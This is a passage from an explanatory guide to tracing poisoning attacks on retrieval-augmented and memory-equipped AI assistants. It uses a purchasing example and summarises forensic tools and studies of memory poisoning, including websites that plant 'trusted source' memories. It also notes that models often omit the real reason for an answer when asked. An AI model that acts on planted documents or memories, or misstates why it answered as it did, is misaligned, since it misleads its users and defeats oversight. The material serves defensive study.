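If the assistant recommends Cedar in none of 20 repeats in the second step, its true rate of doing so is probably below 14%. The buyer may have received a rare answer, the model may have changed, or the saved copy may lack something that mattered, such as a memory.

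How far the investigation can go depends on what the system saved:

| What the system saved | What the investigator can do |
|---|---|
| Only the rationale | Check the cited statements and look for an admission |
| The rationale and a list of retrieved pages | Also list suspects, although the pages may have changed |
| The full prompt, but not the model version | Run the task again, but a new model may explain any difference |
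| The full prompt, model version and settings | Repeat the answer, narrow the list and confirm the cause |
| All of this and dated copies of the memory store | Also find out when a memory appeared |

With only the rationale, the investigator can't do steps 2 to 5. The Cedar answer cites documents 2, 3 and 6, so nothing in it leads to document 8. Repeating the search doesn't solve this, because the assistant might read different documents today.

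*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a suitable log for a RAG system. It contains the retrieved passages and their ranks, the passages the application actually put in the prompt, the complete prompt and answer, and each passage's position in the prompt. The position lets an investigator later remove a few words without changing anything else.

### Searching a document collection

Removing texts from one saved prompt can identify the planted texts the model read. But an attacker may have planted more in the collection, and these can move up to replace any that the company deletes.

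*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a program that traces a wrong answer to the planted texts behind it. The program starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported, and retrieves the five texts closest to the question. A language model then judges separately whether each text is meant to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct. The program sets aside the texts that are and retrieves again from the rest of the collection, until it has five texts that pass.

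On three sets of questions, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the honest ones it examined. The researchers also asked the answering model to explain which texts it had used. This method missed 17% to 33% of the texts with planted false evidence, but at most 1.6% of those with planted instructions. This result, the only one in the study based on the model's stated reasons, suggests that models may be worse at reporting false evidence than at reporting instructions. However, each question had five planted texts with the same aim, and the model may not have relied on all of them.

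RAGForensics did much worse against texts designed to make a system refuse to answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers found that it missed 54% to 87% of such texts on two sets of questions. They think instructions in the texts misled the model that judged them.

Their newer program, RAGOrigin, relies less on one model's judgment:

1. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and divides it into groups of five texts. The model answers the question from one group at a time until half of the groups tried no longer produce the wrong answer. If only the first group produces it, the program stops after the second and has ten candidates.
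2. It gives each candidate three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from the text, and how probable the text makes the wrong answer.
3. It averages the scores and divides the candidates into two clusters. It labels the cluster with the higher average as planted.

If $ES$, $SC$ and $GC$ are the three scores for a text $u$, in that order, its responsibility score is:

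$$RS(u) = \frac{\overline{ES}(u) + \overline{SC}(u) + \overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

The bars mean that the program first converts each score to a common scale, the number of standard deviations above or below the average candidate.

Across nine kinds of attack and five sets of questions, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the legitimate candidate texts and missed at most about 1% of the planted ones. Deleting the flagged texts reduced the attacks' success rate from 69–100% to at most 1%. Each case took about two seconds on a large server. RAGOrigin also found pairs of planted texts that worked only in combination, missing at most 2% of them. The study did not measure the models' stated reasons.

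These low error rates depend on the range of candidates. When the researchers considered only the five retrieved texts, RAGOrigin missed up to 80% of the planted ones, probably because most of the five were planted and the clustering still put some of them in the unplanted group. If nobody has planted anything, the program still divides the candidates in two and wrongly labels one cluster as planted.

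Zhang and colleagues therefore also check whether an error comes from the model itself by asking the question without any documents and seeing whether the same wrong answer comes back. This correctly identified 97% of the errors that models had made without an attack. But it wouldn't rule out an attack when the error comes from a document that is outdated but not malicious, since the wrong answer would appear only when the model reads that document.

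Both programs could also flag honest documents in the purchasing example. Cedar's own quotation is relevant to the question and makes the assistant more likely to recommend Cedar, so either program might flag it along with document 8. Removing both documents would make the assistant switch to Birch, which would seem to confirm that both were to blame. The investigator should therefore also remove each flagged document separately, and change only Cedar's delivery time instead of deleting its whole quotation.

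### Locating the planted words

A planted sentence may be part of an otherwise useful page, for example if someone has edited a Wikipedia article. Deleting the page would then lose accurate information too. Cui and Liu's program, RAGCharacter, tries to locate the exact characters responsible. It works from the saved prompt and masks parts of it:

1. It looks for the wording of the wrong answer in the highest-ranked passage that contains it, masks those words and runs the model again. If the error disappears, it stops.
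2. Otherwise, it masks up to five passages one at a time and picks the one with the greatest effect.
3. Within that passage, it masks up to five sentences and then, if necessary, up to 12 shorter phrases.
4. It repeatedly halves the most influential stretch, to no fewer than four characters, to find the smallest part whose removal stops the error.

If the error persists, the program masks the text it has found and searches again, for up to three rounds.

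Cui and Liu tested this with five kinds of attack, six models and two sets of questions. RAGCharacter's average F1 score, counted by character, was 0.86 to 0.98 on the first set and 0.69 to 0.96 on the second. Up to 13% of the characters it marked on the first set, and up to 23% on the second, were not part of the planted text. They did not examine the models' stated reasons.

RAGCharacter reports two stretches of text, one found by matching the wrong answer's wording and one found by masking. The published scores rate the first, so they give little evidence of how well the masking search works. They also cover only cases where the model repeated a planted wrong answer, which suits a search for matching words. GPT-5-mini, one of the newer models tested, declined to answer 88% to 97% of the time, so it contributed few of the scored cases.

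Cui and Liu acknowledge that their method may favour attacks that state the wrong answer explicitly. In the purchasing example, a search for "Cedar" could find the sentence in document 8 that calls Cedar the better choice but miss the one about Birch's failure rate. Masking each sentence separately, and then both together, would show which affect the answer.

### Someone has to notice the wrong answer

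All three programs rely on someone reporting a problem first. That is reasonable when a system names the wrong chief executive of a company, but a plausible recommendation of Cedar gives the buyer no reason to complain. Nobody will investigate unless the buyer compares prices, a monitor flags the answer, or the company routinely reruns tasks without outside pages.

The programs also rely on the report being honest. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could report a correct answer as wrong to get the company to delete legitimate documents. For example, Cedar could complain about every recommendation of Birch. The researchers advise having a person check such reports before anyone removes a text.

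### When the cause is in the assistant's memory

The documents may all be harmless if the planted text arrived weeks earlier. Suppose an employee once clicked a button on a trade website, and this saved a memory in the assistant that the buyer considers Cedar the most dependable supplier. The application adds this memory to the prompt without showing it in the conversation. An investigator who tests only the eight documents, removing one at a time, will find that the assistant still recommends Cedar each time.

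Microsoft's February 2026 report shows that real businesses attempt this with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. The companies typically told the assistant to remember them as trusted sources, and in the most aggressive prompts they tried to store whole advertisements.

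The researchers traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website. They also noted that many of the websites had comment sections or forums. If an assistant remembers a whole site as trustworthy, it may also trust text strangers post there.

To find these links, Microsoft advises companies to search email, Teams messages and records of clicked links for addresses that open an AI assistant with a prefilled prompt. The suspicious signs are words such as "remember", "trusted source", "authoritative source", "in future conversations" and "cite". This search has several limits:

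- A match shows that someone received or clicked a link, not that the assistant saved anything.
- Someone can write a prompt that avoids these words, and an honest prompt can contain them.
- The search tool in Microsoft's example covers at most 30 days of raw data, while a memory can last much longer.
- An email search can't find a memory that came from a web page or document the assistant read.

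The investigator therefore has to inspect the saved memories directly. Many assistants let users view and delete them, and Microsoft recommends removing any that the user doesn't remember creating. An investigator should copy the memories, with their dates, before deleting any.

Microsoft found that the effect of these prompts varied between assistants and changed over time as companies added protections. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. An old link that has no effect today may still have had one when the employee clicked it.

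### Asking the assistant why

Microsoft also advises users who see a suspicious recommendation to ask the assistant for its reasons and references. It says this can help show whether the recommendation is based on legitimate reasoning or injected instructions.

The advice is useful only if the assistant admits the influence. If it says it prefers Cedar because of a saved preference, the user can look for that memory. If it cites delivery times instead, the memory may still be the cause, since models often leave out the real reason when asked. Hao and colleagues found this for reasons inserted into a model's chain of thought, so the rate may differ for saved memories.

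Even a model's admission that planted context influenced it needs checking. To establish that an agent recalled a memory, *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, requires a record of the memory system supplying the text, and does not accept the agent's later statement about the memory as evidence.

Comparing paired runs with and without the suspicious memory is more reliable. If document 8 is present too, the investigator also has to remove both together, since either alone may be enough to steer the answer.

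The record has to include memories that the application adds automatically, not just those the agent looks up. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) compares two conditions in which the agent's prompt already contained a planted rule and the agent consulted its memory in every trial. In one condition, the memory store also contained the rule and returned it in all 108 trials. In the other, the store never returned the rule, so a log of memory lookups would have missed it even though it was in the prompt.

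### False memories in agents

Researchers have begun to measure how often planted text gets into an agent's memory and affects later work. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied documents that make an assistant save a false fact about its user. They identified three conditions for success. The assistant has to save the memory, the memory system has to retrieve it in a later conversation, and the assistant has to act on it:

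$$P(\text{steered}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The first probability varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15 of the 200 tests that aimed to influence an agent's actions. With all three stages combined, one set-up produced the attacker's intended behaviour in 41% to 74% of conversation tests.

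The paper also gives a range of 60% to 89% for tasks in which an agent takes actions, but describes it inconsistently. The abstract defines it as how often retrieved memories led to the intended action, while the introduction defines it as how often the system retrieved those memories. All these figures measure behaviour, not whether the assistants named the memory as a reason.

In some systems, a separate program decides what to save after a conversation ends. The transcript may then contain no sign of the new memory, and a filter that checks only the assistant's own actions would miss it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced the number of false memories, but none worked reliably across models and against attackers who adapted.

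Deleting the original memory may not be enough. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one planted instruction to a single tool return, then let agents continue ordinary tasks for several sessions. They distinguish *persistence*, in which the agent retrieves the original entry, from *propagation*, in which later sessions write the planted content into other entries. For example, if the purchasing assistant acts on a false preference for Cedar, it may save a note that the buyer chose Cedar again, which looks like a record of the buyer's own decision.

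None of the five memory systems they tested was immune. They judged whether the agents' later actions and answers served the attacker's aim, not whether the agents disclosed why. To find copies, they compared the store before and after a session. An investigator can do this only if the system keeps dated snapshots of the store.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning, and that agents which save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. One proposed defence compares the reasoning associated with different memories and looks for outliers. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that this can't work for memories that contain only facts, since they have no reasoning to compare. A saved preference for Cedar is one such memory.

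Cleaning a store also requires knowing where each entry came from. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test that plants 30 false entries in a memory store, applies a clean-up method and gives it this score:

$$RC = H(ER, UR) \times RR$$

Here $ER$ measures how completely the method removes planted entries, $UR$ how much useful memory it keeps, and $RR$ how well it prevents planted content from returning. $H$ is the harmonic mean, which is zero if either value is zero. Doing nothing and erasing the whole store therefore both score zero.

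Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036 because the planted entries were plausible false facts. Recording where each entry came from helped recovery most. The same researchers designed both the test and the memory format that keeps these records, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The test measured the state of the memory store, not the reasons an agent gave.

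For the purchasing assistant, such a record would let the investigator remove the entry that came from the trade website and every note derived from it, and keep the buyer's real preferences. The investigator should then repeat the valve comparison in a new conversation, and again after a few ordinary sessions in case a copy of the false preference has survived.
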